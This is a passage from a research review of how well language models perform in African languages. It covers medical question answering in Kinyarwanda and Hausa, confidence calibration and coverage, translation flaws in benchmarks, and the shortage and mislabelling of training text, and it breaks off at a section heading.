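The Rwandan questions provide better evidence, because clinicians marked the answers and the questions were not translated from English. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, asked 101 community health workers to record questions in Kinyarwanda about typical patients. They collected answers from five models and from local doctors and nurses. Clinicians then scored the answers to about 400 questions in English and 105 in Kinyarwanda, out of 5 on each of eleven criteria. Four of the models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash, averaged only 0.15 points less in Kinyarwanda and still scored higher than the local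 clinicians. The fifth, the open medical model Meditron-70B, gave no usable answers in Kinyarwanda.

Evaluators marked down the doctors' and nurses' short answers mostly for leaving things out, so outscoring them is less impressive than it sounds. The small difference between the English and Kinyarwanda scores is more convincing, although the scores come from different questions.

### Malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in Hausa

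Many clinics with poor internet access could not use GPT-5.4 or Gemini. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, tested the kind of model such a clinic could run on its own computer. They wrote 12 questions in English, four each on malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, and a fluent speaker wrote matching versions in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. For each disease, one question asks for the treatment, one describes an emergency, one invites a dangerous action and one asks whether a traditional remedy is enough. In one question, a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months asks about stopping the drugs early, which is a main cause of drug resistance.

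Two fluent Hausa speakers, neither a clinician, separately marked all 128 answers against Nigeria's national treatment guidelines. A correct answer scored 2, a vague or partial one 1, a wrong, missing or unintelligible one 0, and a harmful one −1.

Five of the six models had 4 to 9 billion parameters and were tested in compressed versions that run on an ordinary computer. Their average score was 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. By the original labels, 5% of their English answers and 38% of their Hausa answers were harmful.

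The 38% figure for Hausa depends on what counts as harm. The raters agreed well on whether an answer was correct but poorly on whether it was harmful, with a kappa of 0.22 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Nearly all of the 22 disagreements were about garbled or evasive Hausa replies to emergencies. One rater considered these replies harmful because the patient would not learn that they needed urgent care, but the other did not. After seeing the disagreements, Gabriel and colleagues ruled that such replies are harmful in an emergency, but that garbled replies to other questions are not. That rule lowers the Hausa figure to 25%, still five times the English one.

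The local models failed in different ways:

- Gemma 2 9B held up best, averaging 0.67 in Hausa, but it often refused to answer.
- MedGemma 4B, a medical model, ran out of time on most Hausa questions.
- Llama 3.1 8B answered a good number of them in Swahili, an unrelated language.
- Qwen2.5 7B fell furthest, from 1.83 to −0.33, and was among the models that most often gave harmful answers.

Readers will probably ignore gibberish, but they may well act on a fluent answer that recommends the wrong drug. Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 all date from 2024. Open models have since become much better at reading African languages, so newer small models may be safer.

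The sixth model, a frontier model accessed through Google's Gemini service, averaged 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa and gave no harmful answers. But some calls to it failed. The five local models answered 24 questions each, which accounts for 120 of the 128 answers and leaves eight for the frontier model, probably four in each language. If a model gave harmful answers 38% of the time, four answers would all be harmless about one time in seven. The high average is better evidence than the absence of harmful answers, and it fits the Rwandan results.

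Gabriel and colleagues marked answers against Nigerian guidelines, whereas the *HealMed* reference answers are translations of English ones. Correct advice can differ between countries, as Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) note in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*. For example, American and German guidelines use different tools to decide whom to treat for osteoporosis. A model might therefore earn full marks in *HealMed* for Swahili advice that a Tanzanian clinic could not follow. Bui and colleagues also surveyed 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States on whether a model should give the same medical answer in every language. Anthropologists mostly wanted answers adapted to the local culture, while doctors and language-technology researchers were split.

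### Calibration, ranking and coverage

On a multiple-choice question, a model gives each option letter a probability, and researchers use the probability of the letter it picks as the model's confidence. Many proprietary services do not provide these probabilities, so most of the evidence is about open models.

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. To measure this, researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

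ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

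A model can do well on ECE and badly on AUROC. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested small versions of eight open model families in more than 100 languages. On the translated exam MMMLU, Llama 3 had an ECE of 4.6% in English, 23.8% in Swahili and 8.2% in Yoruba. Its ECE was fairly low in Yoruba because it was unsure of nearly all its answers and got only 27.4% of them right, barely above chance. Its confidence was little use for telling right answers from wrong ones in Yoruba, where its AUROC was 0.58, against 0.80 in English.

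Coverage at English-level risk, which Grimbly calls "coverage-to-match-risk", is closer to what a clinic needs to know. It is the largest share of questions a model can answer in another language, starting with those it is most confident about, without a higher error rate than it has in English. Suppose a model gets 20% of questions wrong in English. It answers ten questions in Zulu, and ranked from most to least confident, its answers are right, right, wrong, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong, wrong, wrong. If the clinic accepts the top two answers, none are wrong. If it accepts three, a third are wrong, and accepting more never brings the error rate back down to 20%. Coverage is therefore two questions out of ten, or 20%.

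The ranking in this example is good, with an AUROC of 0.875, but one wrong answer with the third-highest confidence greatly reduces the coverage. A perfect ranking would put the four right answers first, and the clinic could then accept five answers with one error, for a coverage of 50%.

### Confidence in 16 African languages

Grimbly measured all of this on AfriMMLU, a set of 500 MMLU questions that professional translators translated into 16 African languages, including Amharic, Igbo, Sesotho, Shona, Xhosa and Zulu. It is not a medical test, and its five subjects include elementary mathematics and geography. The main results are for seven open models given instructions in English. The table gives each model's English result, followed by its average over the African languages.

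| Model | % correct | AUROC | Coverage at English-level risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | 55 → 31 | 0.73 → 0.54 | 4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 69 → 33 | 0.77 → 0.58 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69 → 34 | 0.82 → 0.58 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61 → 33 | 0.79 → 0.60 | 12 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69 → 38 | 0.84 → 0.63 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82 → 39 | 0.90 → 0.63 | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 80 → 40 | 0.88 → 0.63 | 9 |

Overall, AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. A health service that insisted on the English error rate could accept answers to only 7.6% of questions in the African languages (95% interval 5.1 to 10.4%). This coverage was highest in Swahili, at about 20%, and below 10% in most of the other languages. Grimbly chose each cut-off with the answers already known, whereas a real service would have to set it in advance.

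The models got about 35% of the African-language questions right, compared with 69% of the English ones. If every right answer had ranked above every wrong one, coverage would have been 50.8%, because any longer list of answers would have been less than 69% correct. Low accuracy therefore explains about half of the shortfall from 100%, and poor ranking explains the rest.

### Why the gap depends on the choice of English questions

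A model's confidence may look worse in Zulu because it really is worse, or because the questions are harder for the model in Zulu. Confidence tends to rank answers badly on hard questions in any language, including English. Grimbly tried to separate the two explanations by changing which English questions were used for comparison. He scored how hard each question is in English by the error rate of up to 5,226 other open models.

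| Comparison | English AUROC minus African AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All questions in both | 0.216 | 0.198 to 0.233 |
| Hardest English questions against all African ones | −0.015 | −0.056 to 0.039 |
| The same hardest questions in both | 0.046 | 0.001 to 0.101 |
| Equal English difficulty | 0.191 | 0.172 to 0.209 |

For the second row, Grimbly started with the hardest English question and added easier ones until English accuracy rose to the African level of about 35%, at which point the gap disappeared. A full English exam mixes questions that a model can answer easily with others that it can only guess at. A model gets a good AUROC if it is confident on the easy ones and unsure on the hard ones. Without the easy questions, most of that advantage disappears. On the hardest tenth, the English AUROC was only 0.54, and the models answered many of those questions confidently but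 wrongly.

The gap depends on which English questions remain, not on low accuracy alone. When Grimbly instead discarded correct English answers at random until the accuracies matched, the gap stayed the same. The result in the second row therefore means that the models' confidence is about as unreliable on ordinary questions in African languages as on the hardest questions in English.

The equal-difficulty comparison keeps all the questions. Grimbly sorted them into ten equal groups by English difficulty, calculated the English and African AUROC within each group, and averaged the results. Because the questions in each group are about equally hard, separating easy questions from hard ones no longer raises the English AUROC. The AUROC gap fell only from 0.216 to 0.191. With another way of scoring difficulty and other ways of weighting the groups, between 54% and 91% of the gap remained.

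This still does not prove that the models are worse at judging their own answers in African languages, because the questions in a group are equally hard only in English. In the four easiest groups, the models were 46 to 56 points less accurate in the African languages, while in the hardest group they were only one point less accurate. The AUROC gap was also largest where the accuracy gap was largest. A simple sum that every model solves in English can be a hard question in Ewe, and a model's confidence may be unreliable there, as it is on hard English questions.

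A Zulu speaker has the same problem under either explanation, since real users send easy questions as well as hard ones. The difference matters more to developers, because if the trouble is that the questions are harder, a model that learns to answer more of them will also get better at ranking its correct answers above its wrong ones. Grimbly found that AUROC rises with accuracy along roughly one curve for English and African languages together, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

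### Why recalibration does not raise coverage

Developers often correct poor calibration by adjusting a model's confidence values after it produces them. Grimbly used a common method, Platt scaling, which adjusts each value with a rising curve fitted to the model's past results. If answers given with 80% confidence were right only 35% of the time, the curve turns 80% into 35%. Fitting a separate curve for each model and language cut the average ECE in the African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05.

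Coverage after the adjustment was 7.5%. Because the curve always rises, the answers stay in the same order of confidence. In the Zulu example above, the confident mistake stays in third place, so the clinic can still accept only two of the ten answers. AUROC does not change either. Recalibration is still worth doing, because a user who sees 35% is better warned than one who sees 80%, but it doesn't make any more answers safe to use.

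Raising coverage requires a more accurate model or a method that changes how answers are ranked by confidence. Zhou and colleagues read confidence from layers shortly before the last one, which improved calibration for most languages other than English. The method targets calibration, but it could also raise coverage, because different layers may rank answers differently.

Patients never see these probabilities, but they can ask a chatbot how sure it is. When Grimbly had the models state their confidence as a percentage, the AUROC in African languages was only 0.54, and the ECE was 0.56, compared with 0.43 for the probabilities on the same questions. In English, the stated percentages and the probabilities had the same ECE. A patient who asks models like these how sure they are of a Zulu answer therefore learns almost nothing about whether it is correct.

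The models in Grimbly's study are all open, have at most 32 billion parameters and date from 2024 or 2025. Most are Qwen models. Frontier models answer far more African-language questions correctly, so their coverage should be much higher, but the study did not measure it.

### Confidence thresholds in commercial systems

In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested newer proprietary models on a simpler task: working out what a user wanted, such as setting an alarm or hearing the time. They used services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity that return a probability for each option of a fixed question. The software acted only if the top probability was at least 0.9 and otherwise sent the request to a person. For "hey siri what's the time", OpenAI's gpt-6-luna chose the right option with a probability of 0.98 in English and 0.52 in Swahili, so the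 Swahili speaker would have had to wait for a person.

Across 1,000 such requests, gpt-6-luna handled 59% automatically in English and 36% in Swahili. Its error rate on the requests it handled was no higher than 8.1% in any of the 51 languages. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was also about the same in every language, so a developer who checked only calibration would have missed the gap in how many requests it handled.

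The difference was larger for requests that native speakers of 16 African languages had written themselves. Among requests that gpt-6-luna classified correctly in both the original and a human English translation, it handled the English version 28.5 percentage points more often. The gaps for the other two services were 25.0 and 33.4 points. Setting a separate threshold for each language does not remove the problem. When Yao and colleagues chose thresholds that allowed 5% errors in each language on the 51-language test, gpt-6-luna still handled 57.8% of requests in English, compared with an average of 40.5% in the other languages.

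Sorting requests is much easier than answering medical questions, so these coverage figures can't be compared with Grimbly's 7.6%. The software mostly errs by holding back correct answers, which is safer than acting on wrong ones and is tolerable where a nurse is free to take the question.

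## Whether translated tests measure the gap fairly

In 2024, GPT-4o scored 16 points lower on Belebele in Zulu than in English. That is evidence of weaker reading in Zulu only if the Zulu version is a faithful translation and its questions are no harder for a fluent reader than the English ones. How much the score matters to Zulu speakers also depends on whether the questions cover what they need to know. Each of these conditions is only partly met. But translation errors probably account for no more than about a quarter of GPT-4o's average gap in 2024, and for a much smaller share of the gap for weak open models. They matter more for the newest models, whose gaps in some languages are only a few points.

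### Checks on the translations

Alhanai and colleagues checked Winogrande, the fill-in-the-blank test, more closely than their other tests. Freelancers translated it into eight languages, and other freelancers corrected the translations, changing between 4.9% of the questions (in Sesotho) and 65.3% (in Shona). Two more people per language then rated the finished translations, along with the existing Afrikaans, Xhosa and Zulu ones. At least one rater judged 5.3% of the translations "completely wrong", but both did so for only 0.2%.

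The number of corrections depends on both the quality of the first draft and how much the validator likes to rewrite. In the finished test, the Shona and Sesotho translations were about equally good: at least one rater judged 3.3% of the Shona questions and 2.9% of the Sesotho questions wrong. The raters rarely agreed on which translations were bad. Their kappa was highest in Shona, at 0.21, and slightly below zero in Zulu, which is no better than chance.

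The translation errors don't match the gaps well. Raters judged 5.6% of the questions badly translated in both Afrikaans and Zulu, yet GPT-4o scored 4.2 points lower on Winogrande in Afrikaans than in English and 15.6 points lower in Zulu. Amharic had the fewest bad translations, 0.4%, but GPT-4o's second-lowest score. Igbo and Bambara fit the expected pattern better, with low scores and about 11% of questions judged badly translated.

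Nobody rated the medical questions this way, but the team measured how many words each translation shared with Google Translate's version. In Bambara, the overlap was above 0.95 out of 1 for 79% of the medical questions. When Winogrande translations passed the same threshold, the team warned the translators that they were relying too heavily on machine translation. The professional Bambara translation of the medical questions may therefore be mostly Google Translate's output.

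Belebele took its passages from FLORES-200, whose makers accepted translations that scored above 90 out of 100 in a quality review. Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages*, had native speakers reread the two public parts of FLORES-200 in Hausa, Sepedi, Tsonga and Zulu.

| Language | Sentences corrected, part 1 (of 997) | Word edits per corrected sentence | Sentences corrected, part 2 (of 1,012) | Word edits per corrected sentence |
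|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 63.4% | 4.9 | 6.9% | 10.2 |
| Sepedi | 6.7% | 7.0 | 6.1% | 6.6 |
| Tsonga | no figures | no figures | 8.2% | 6.6 |
| Zulu | 19.1% | 2.8 | 22.3% | 3.9 |

The two Hausa figures are so far apart that the reviewers probably worked to different standards, correcting almost everything in one part and only the worst sentences in the other. More seriously, several of the Hausa text's wrong word choices match Google Translate's, and Abdulmumin and colleagues suspect that machine translation produced many of the sentences. The organisation Planned Parenthood, for instance, became "planned parents". Belebele's makers kept machine translation out of their own work but could not keep it out of passages they took from elsewhere.

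Many of the errors corrected in the translations would not affect a reader's answers, such as inconsistent names for the months in Zulu, or missing spaces and misspellings in Sepedi. Others could, such as a Sepedi sentence about a Caesarean birth that made Nadia both the baby and the patient, or a Zulu sentence about a protest in Whitehall, the London street, that translated the name as "white wall". The Zulu reviewers changed roughly 4% of the words, which is enough to spoil some questions but hardly enough to explain why GPT-4o got 20% wrong in Zulu and 4% in English.

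### Human against machine translation

Testing the same model on a different translation is another way to find out how much the translation matters. The table compares GPT-4o's scores on the human translations with its scores on the versions that Alhanai and colleagues translated from the English, mostly with Google Translate. The medical columns pool the same 604 questions as before.

| GPT-4o, % correct, 2024 | Belebele, human translation | Belebele, machine translation | Medical, human translation | Medical, machine translation |
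|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (original) | 95.9 | 95.9 | 80.1 | 80.1 |
| Afrikaans | 94.4 | 94.8 | 77.6 | 78.8 |
| Xhosa | 82.8 | 86.8 | 70.7 | 70.4 |
| Shona | 81.0 | 85.7 | 71.9 | 70.9 |
| Sesotho | 80.0 | 88.0 | 62.7 | 71.4 |
| Zulu | 79.7 | 86.0 | 69.9 | 71.0 |
| Amharic | 78.0 | 76.8 | 64.2 | 58.1 |
| Sepedi | 77.2 | 86.3 | 64.6 | 65.7 |
| Setswana | 77.0 | 80.4 | 62.9 | 63.2 |
| Tsonga | 76.8 | 81.4 | 58.1 | 65.2 |
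| Igbo | 71.3 | 81.4 | 56.5 | 64.7 |
| Bambara | 38.3 | 41.4 | 37.4 | 38.2 |
| Mean of the 11 African languages | 76.0 | 80.8 | 63.3 | 65.2 |

GPT-4o did better on the machine-translated Belebele than on the human-translated version in ten of the eleven languages, and its average gap with English fell from 19.9 to 15.1 points. Human translators may have made mistakes that Google Translate didn't. Machine translation may also be easier for a model to read, because it tends to follow the English closely and models have probably learned from a good deal of machine-translated text on the web. Alhanai and colleagues suggest the second explanation, and the FLORES corrections support it. If human mistakes were the main cause, GPT-4o should have gained more from machine translation in Zulu, where reviewers corrected 21% of the sentences, than in Sepedi, where they corrected 6%. It gained 6.3 points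 in Zulu and 9.1 in Sepedi.

GPT-4o scored equally well on reading comprehension in Sesotho and Zulu, but 7 points lower on the medical questions in Sesotho. On the machine translations, its medical scores in the two languages were level, so the professional Sesotho translation probably caused the gap. That translation was also unusually different from Google Translate's version, sharing less than half its words with it in 60% of the questions. Machine translation also raised scores in Igbo and Tsonga by 7 to 8 points. In Amharic, however, GPT-4o scored 6 points higher on the professional translation.

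In 2026, *HealMed* tested 14 models on machine-translated medical questions and again on versions that two medical experts had revised, then subtracted any change in the English scores. Scores moved up or down by an average of 5.8 points in Zulu and 3.8 in Swahili. The revisions raised scores on some tests, including the BioNLI inference test in Zulu (by 3.2 points) and MedNLI in Swahili (by 3.3 points), and lowered them on others.

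Shifts that large are surprising, because the experts changed only 1.1% of the Zulu words and rated the original Zulu translations 4.6 out of 5 for accuracy. Chance probably accounts for much of the movement. Each multiple-choice dataset has 75 questions, and each model answered each question once, at a setting that leaves some randomness in its replies. If a quarter of a weak model's answers switched between right and wrong when it retook the same test, its score would change by 4 to 5 points on average. Averaging the size of the shifts without regard to direction includes this random change in the measured effect of translation.

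Experts sometimes revise translations that were not wrong. The Thai and Japanese clinicians consulted for *HealMed* often prefer English for terms such as laboratory tests, and some of the changes restored the English. The Tsonga reviewers of FLORES instead replaced "Type 1" in the name of the disease with a fully Tsonga phrase. A nurse who works partly in English might find the original clearer, so a test in pure Tsonga may be harder to understand than the language people use in clinics.

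### How much of the gap translation could explain

The raters' judgements give a rough estimate of how much translation errors could add to the gap on Winogrande. GPT-4o scored 83.9% in English, where guessing would score 50%. If it had to guess on all of the 5.3% of questions that at least one rater judged wrong, it would lose about 1.8 points. Its average gap between English and the African languages was 19.1 points.

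Results on the machine-translated tests suggest that translation accounts for somewhat more of the gap. Switching to these tests closed 4.8 of the 19.9 points on Belebele, about a quarter of the gap, and 1.9 of the 16.8 points on the medical questions, about a ninth. Some of the gain probably comes from text that is easier for a model rather than more accurate. But Google Translate also makes mistakes, so a flawless translation might have closed a little more. For Llama 3 70B, machine translation closed only 1.9 of the 53.4 points on Belebele, because a better translation does little to help a model that can barely read the language.

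Alhanai and colleagues also had the human translations machine-translated back into English. GPT-4o scored lower on these questions than on the English originals. This drop in score includes the effect of errors from both translations, so it is an upper limit on the drop caused by the human translation alone.

| GPT-4o on 604 medical questions | English original | Translated back into English | In the African language |
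|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 80.1 | 75.5 | 64.2 |
| Sepedi | 80.1 | 73.7 | 64.6 |
| Bambara | 80.1 | 60.4 | 37.4 |

In Amharic, the human translation can account for at most 4.6 of the 15.9 points between GPT-4o's English and Amharic scores. The limit is 6.4 of 15.5 points in Sepedi and 19.7 of 42.7 in Bambara, so at least half of the Bambara gap comes from the model. These limits assume that the software did not correct any mistakes when translating back into English. This is less certain for Bambara, because that translation is mostly Google's own and so is easy for Google to reverse. We can learn little from this method about Belebele in Bambara, because GPT-4o scored only 49.1% after the passages and questions were translated back into English, and either translation could be at fault.

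The scores of stronger models also limit how much of the gap translation errors can explain. GPT-5.4 scored 5.7 points lower in Zulu than in English on the expert-reviewed medical questions, so most of the translated text must be clear enough for a capable reader. Qwen2.5 72B scored 51.3 points lower on the same questions, and only a small part of that drop can be due to the translation. But a strong model may recognise a well-known exam question despite a poor translation and answer it from memory, which weakens this argument.

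Even if translation had caused every shift in *HealMed*, and every shift had worked against the models, it would account for 5.8 points, a fifth of the 28.9 that the 14 models lost on average in Zulu. But 5.8 points is as much as GPT-5.4's whole gap. For the best models, an expert review of the translations can't show whether the remaining gap comes from the model or the test, so a developer who wants to measure progress in Zulu now needs better translations and more questions than were necessary in 2024.

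Translation can also make a gap look too small. If a model handles Zulu that stays close to the English better than the Zulu people write to each other, its score on a translated exam may overstate how well it would understand a patient.

### Strange sentences and unequal questions

A faithful translation can change how hard a question is. In one Winogrande question, the speaker made more "mistakes" in a history test than "errors" in a maths test, and the model has to choose which were fewer. The Xhosa version uses the same word, *iimpazamo*, for both options, so the question has no answer. Translation can also make a question easier. An English sentence about a rod that broke in someone's grip has a blank that could refer to the rod or the grip. In the Tsonga version, the verb after the blank appears to carry the prefix for the noun class of "rod", which reveals the answer to anyone who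 knows the grammar.

Alhanai and colleagues examined a different source of difficulty, cultural appropriateness. They asked the same two raters per language whether a typical native speaker could find each translated Winogrande sentence strange, incoherent or disrespectful. They compared GPT-4o's scores on the appropriate and inappropriate questions. Because an odd question may be hard in any language, they made the same comparison with the English originals and subtracted the English difference from the translated one.

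On average, GPT-4o scored 3.3 points higher on the appropriate questions than on the inappropriate ones, and 3.0 points higher after controlling for its scores on the same questions in English. The controlled difference ranged from −2.3 points in Igbo to +15.6 in Sepedi. The Sepedi figure is based on only 30 inappropriate questions, and most of it comes from GPT-4o's English scores, which happened to be higher on those 30 (93.3%) than on the others (83.6%). GPT-4 Turbo had no such advantage in Sepedi (−0.8 points), and without Sepedi, GPT-4o's controlled average falls to 1.7.

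The paper also defines "appropriate" in two ways. Its description of the method requires both raters to call a sentence typical, while the caption of its main chart requires only one. About three quarters of the questions are appropriate under the strict definition, but almost 98% would be under the loose one, leaving too few inappropriate questions for a useful comparison. The number of questions behind each result shows that the team used the strict definition.

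It is unclear how far the "inappropriate" label measures culture. The two raters hardly agreed, with a kappa of no more than 0.07 in any language. A program trained to predict which sentences were labeled inappropriate improved from 66% to 80% accuracy when it was also given whether both raters had called the translation good, so many of these sentences may be clumsy translations. Others are odd in English too, such as one in which a man says that a transmission is what he is in need of today.

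The 3-point advantage on appropriate questions explains little of the gap. Only about a fifth of the questions were inappropriate, so dropping them would raise GPT-4o's average score in the African languages by about 0.7 points, while the gap is 19.1 points. Strange sentences are a good reason to write better tests, but they do not explain why models score so much lower in Zulu. The team did not label the medical questions or Belebele for appropriateness.

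### Diseases missing from the tests

Even a perfect Zulu translation of an American medical exam would still reflect American medicine. To test models on questions from African medicine, Nimo, Olatunji and colleagues built *AfriMed-QA* (2024), a collection of 15,000 English questions from more than 60 medical schools in 16 countries. It covers 32 specialties and includes both multiple-choice and open questions. According to Google Research, contributors to part of the collection read a short scenario about a disease and wrote the question they would ask. Clinicians and members of the public then rated the models' answers.

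The 30 models the team tested scored clearly lower on its multiple-choice questions than on MedQA's American exam questions, and scores varied between specialties and countries. As in the translated tests, models specialised in medicine did worse than general ones, and small models had difficulty reaching a pass mark. Members of the public nevertheless consistently preferred the models' answers to clinicians' answers.

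Since all of these questions are in English, a language gap cannot explain the lower scores. Rutunda and colleagues, who tested models on questions from Rwandan health workers, think that differences in diseases, in how patients present and in health facilities probably explain part of the drop. The models' training text may also have included many American exam questions, which would inflate their MedQA scores, and the African questions may have been harder or less clearly worded.

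Datamation's *AfriMed-QA Aims for Improved Medical AI Systems for Africa* quotes a 2025 study, *Mind the Gap*, which concluded that widely used medical tests "underrepresent African disease burdens". Sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that is most common in sub-Saharan Africa, was missing from three of the test sets the study examined. A model could score well on any of those three in Hausa or Igbo and still give dangerous advice to the parents of a child with the disease.

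Because correct advice also differs between countries, *Retrieval-Augmented Clinical Benchmarking for Contextual Model Testing in Kenyan Primary Care* (Mutisya et al., 2025) describes a way to build test questions from Kenya's national clinical guidelines. Software first retrieves the relevant guideline passages, so each question and its answer follow the rules Kenyan clinics work under. The questions cover care at the two primary levels of the Kenyan health system, where most tests based on specialist exams are of little use.

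Tests of this kind measure something translated exams leave out, but they can't replace those exams, because measuring a capability gap requires asking the same questions in both languages. Measuring the effects of language and content together would require questions written for African clinics and then translated, as *AfrIFact* did with its health claims. Translating *AfriMed-QA* into the eleven languages would be a natural next step. The gap on such a test might well be narrower than on MMLU, but perhaps only because the English scores would be lower.

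## The amount and quality of training text

The usual explanation for the capability gap is that models have had too little good text to learn African languages from. This argument rests on four claims: little such text exists, developers lose or spoil much of it when they collect it, models score lower in languages with less text, and their scores rise when they are trained on more. The evidence supports all four, some more firmly than others. But models perform very differently in Zulu, even though their developers could draw on the same web. For a language of Zulu's size, how much of the available text a developer uses seems to matter more than how much exists.

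### How much text there is

Developers take much of their training text from Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages. Only 0.057% of its pages are in an African language, according to *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026), a post by Data Science for Social Impact, a research lab at the University of Pretoria. Azime and colleagues found that African languages make up less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb2, a large collection of web text in languages other than English, while Russian alone makes up 13.3%.

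The Pretoria lab has also gathered the open African text it could find into a single collection. After it removed very short documents and exact duplicates, 16.5 million documents remained, with 18.6 billion tokens in 256 languages. Afrikaans and Swahili account for about half of the tokens and five languages for two thirds, while 173 languages have fewer than a million tokens each. Developers train general-purpose models on trillions of tokens, so the collection is less than 1% of the text used to train one such model.

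Yu and colleagues give counts for individual languages, summed across the web collections FineWeb2, WURA and MADLAD-400. The last column shows each count divided by the total number of speakers given earlier.

| Language | Tokens (millions) | Tokens per speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Afrikaans | 5,303 | 312 |
| Amharic | 989 | 17 |
| Zulu | 350 | 12 |
| Igbo | 318 | 10 |
| Xhosa | 268 | 14 |
| Shona | 263 | 24 |
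| Sesotho | 203 | 15 |
| Setswana | 92 | 7 |
| Tsonga | 25 | 4 |
| Bambara | 9 | 0.6 |
| Sepedi | 9 | 2 |

Most of these counts are probably too high, because all three collections draw on Common Crawl and some pages must appear in more than one. The Amharic count is also higher because its script needs more tokens. Sepedi text came from only one of the three collections, so its count may be too low. These problems don't change the broad picture, in which Afrikaans has about 15 times as much text as Zulu and 600 times as much as Bambara. If a Bambara word takes two tokens on average, the Bambara total is about 4.4 million words, or some 45 novels of 100,000 words each.

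Adebara and colleagues trace the shortage of training text to language policy. Most African governments work in English, French or Portuguese, and so do the major newspapers. Nigeria recognises only three of its 512 Indigenous languages, and only at the regional level. Official status often has little practical effect. For example, the African Union recognises Swahili as an official language but publishes its website and documents in English and French.

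Current policy can't be the whole explanation for how much text each language has. Seven of the languages in the table are official in South Africa, yet Afrikaans, which has the most text of the seven, has about 600 times as much as Sepedi. Past policy may still explain the difference, since Afrikaans was a main language of government and universities for much of the twentieth century.

Some text is online but missing from the archive. The Pretoria lab asked 85 volunteers in 19 countries to list 700 web addresses in 34 languages for Common Crawl to visit. In the crawl that followed in late 2025, the number of Setswana pages rose by 279%. The crawl collected 28.75 million pages from 15,561 web domains and added 343,000 pages in African languages. If those 343,000 pages are among the 28.75 million, about 1.2% of the pages collected were in an African language, as one would expect if African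 websites publish mostly in English and French.

### How text gets lost or spoiled

Web pages are seldom reliably marked with their language, so developers use a program to label them. The program learns from samples in known languages, for example which sequences of letters are common in each, and gives every new page or line the label that fits best. A developer who wants Hausa text keeps the pages labeled as Hausa, so the collection leaves out any Hausa page the program labels as Arabic and includes any English page it labels as Hausa.

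The second kind of mistake is worse for rare languages. Suppose that 10 of every million web pages are in Bambara. GlotLID, one of the best labelling programs, wrongly labels about 0.02% of the text in other languages as a typical African language. At that rate, it would wrongly label about 200 pages as Bambara, so even if it found all ten real ones, 95% of the pages labelled Bambara would be in other languages. The true share should be lower, because researchers measured the rate on test sets full of small, similar languages, and most of the web is in English, which is easier to rule out. The same error rate would hardly matter for French, which has far more pages.

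The rate comes from *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026), which uses 373,230 lines of real web text in 109 languages and dialects to test such programs. More than 80 volunteers labelled lines in languages they knew. Where two or more people labelled the same line, they disagreed on only 3.2% of lines, mostly about varieties of Arabic, so people rarely find the task ambiguous.

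The programs scored much lower on the web text than on clean, professionally translated sentences. The F1 score used here runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a program finds most of the lines in a language and rarely mislabels other lines as that language. GlotLID averaged 96.5 on the translated sentences, over the languages it covers, and 68.6 on the web text. AfroLID, a program made for African languages, fell from 67.9 to 43.5. The two tests cover different languages, which may explain part of the drop.

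For most small languages, the only labelled samples for training language-identification programs are religious texts, mainly Bible translations, and a program trained on scripture is worse at recognising the language of a forum post. GlotLID, one such program, tends to favour religious pages when it sorts web text, so a collection that relies on it may contain a lot of scripture and very little about, say, diabetes.

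Errors can be serious even in larger languages. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used a simple program to remove stray English lines from their data, but they had to exempt Shona and Sesotho because the program mistook too many genuine lines in those languages for English.

The test probably makes the programs look better than they are, because the volunteers saw only pages that existing programs had picked out as possible matches for their language. Pages that every program missed were left out of the test.

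Using a large language model to label the language of a text does not solve the problem. On a sample from six test sets, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 91.8 on 76 widely covered languages, close to GlotLID's 93.5, but on African languages it scored 66.6 to GlotLID's 90.6. Some of the test text is from the Bible, which GlotLID was also trained on, so its lead on ordinary web pages may be smaller. GSMA (2026), the mobile operators' association, has since announced CommonLingua, an open program built with the company Pleias that covers 61 African languages.

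*Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) reports an audit in which 51 volunteers read samples from 205 single-language parts of five well-known web collections. At least 15 of the parts contained no correct sentences. In mC4, a collection that Google used to train a multilingual model, an average of 72.4% of the sentences in each language were acceptable, 16.0% were in the wrong language and 11.4% were not language at all. Weighted by the size of each language, the acceptable share rises to 92.7%, because the larger languages were cleaner than the smaller ones. The audit focused on the smallest languages, so these averages describe the worst part of each collection.

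Collections have improved since then. Google had identified the languages in mC4 with CLD3, which had the lowest F1 score in the comparison of programs on the 76 languages, 61.6 against GlotLID's 91.6. WURA, one of the three collections in the token counts above, consists of text from mC4 that was inspected and cleaned, plus text from African websites.

But cleaning can also remove good text. The Pretoria lab shortlisted 892,000 pages from the enlarged Common Crawl that might be in African languages, and kept the 109,062 on which AfroLID and GlotLID agreed. Since AfroLID is often wrong on web text, the lab must have discarded some good pages. Yu and colleagues were even stricter with sentences paired with their translations, keeping 4 million of a billion pairs.

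### Do scores follow the amount of text?

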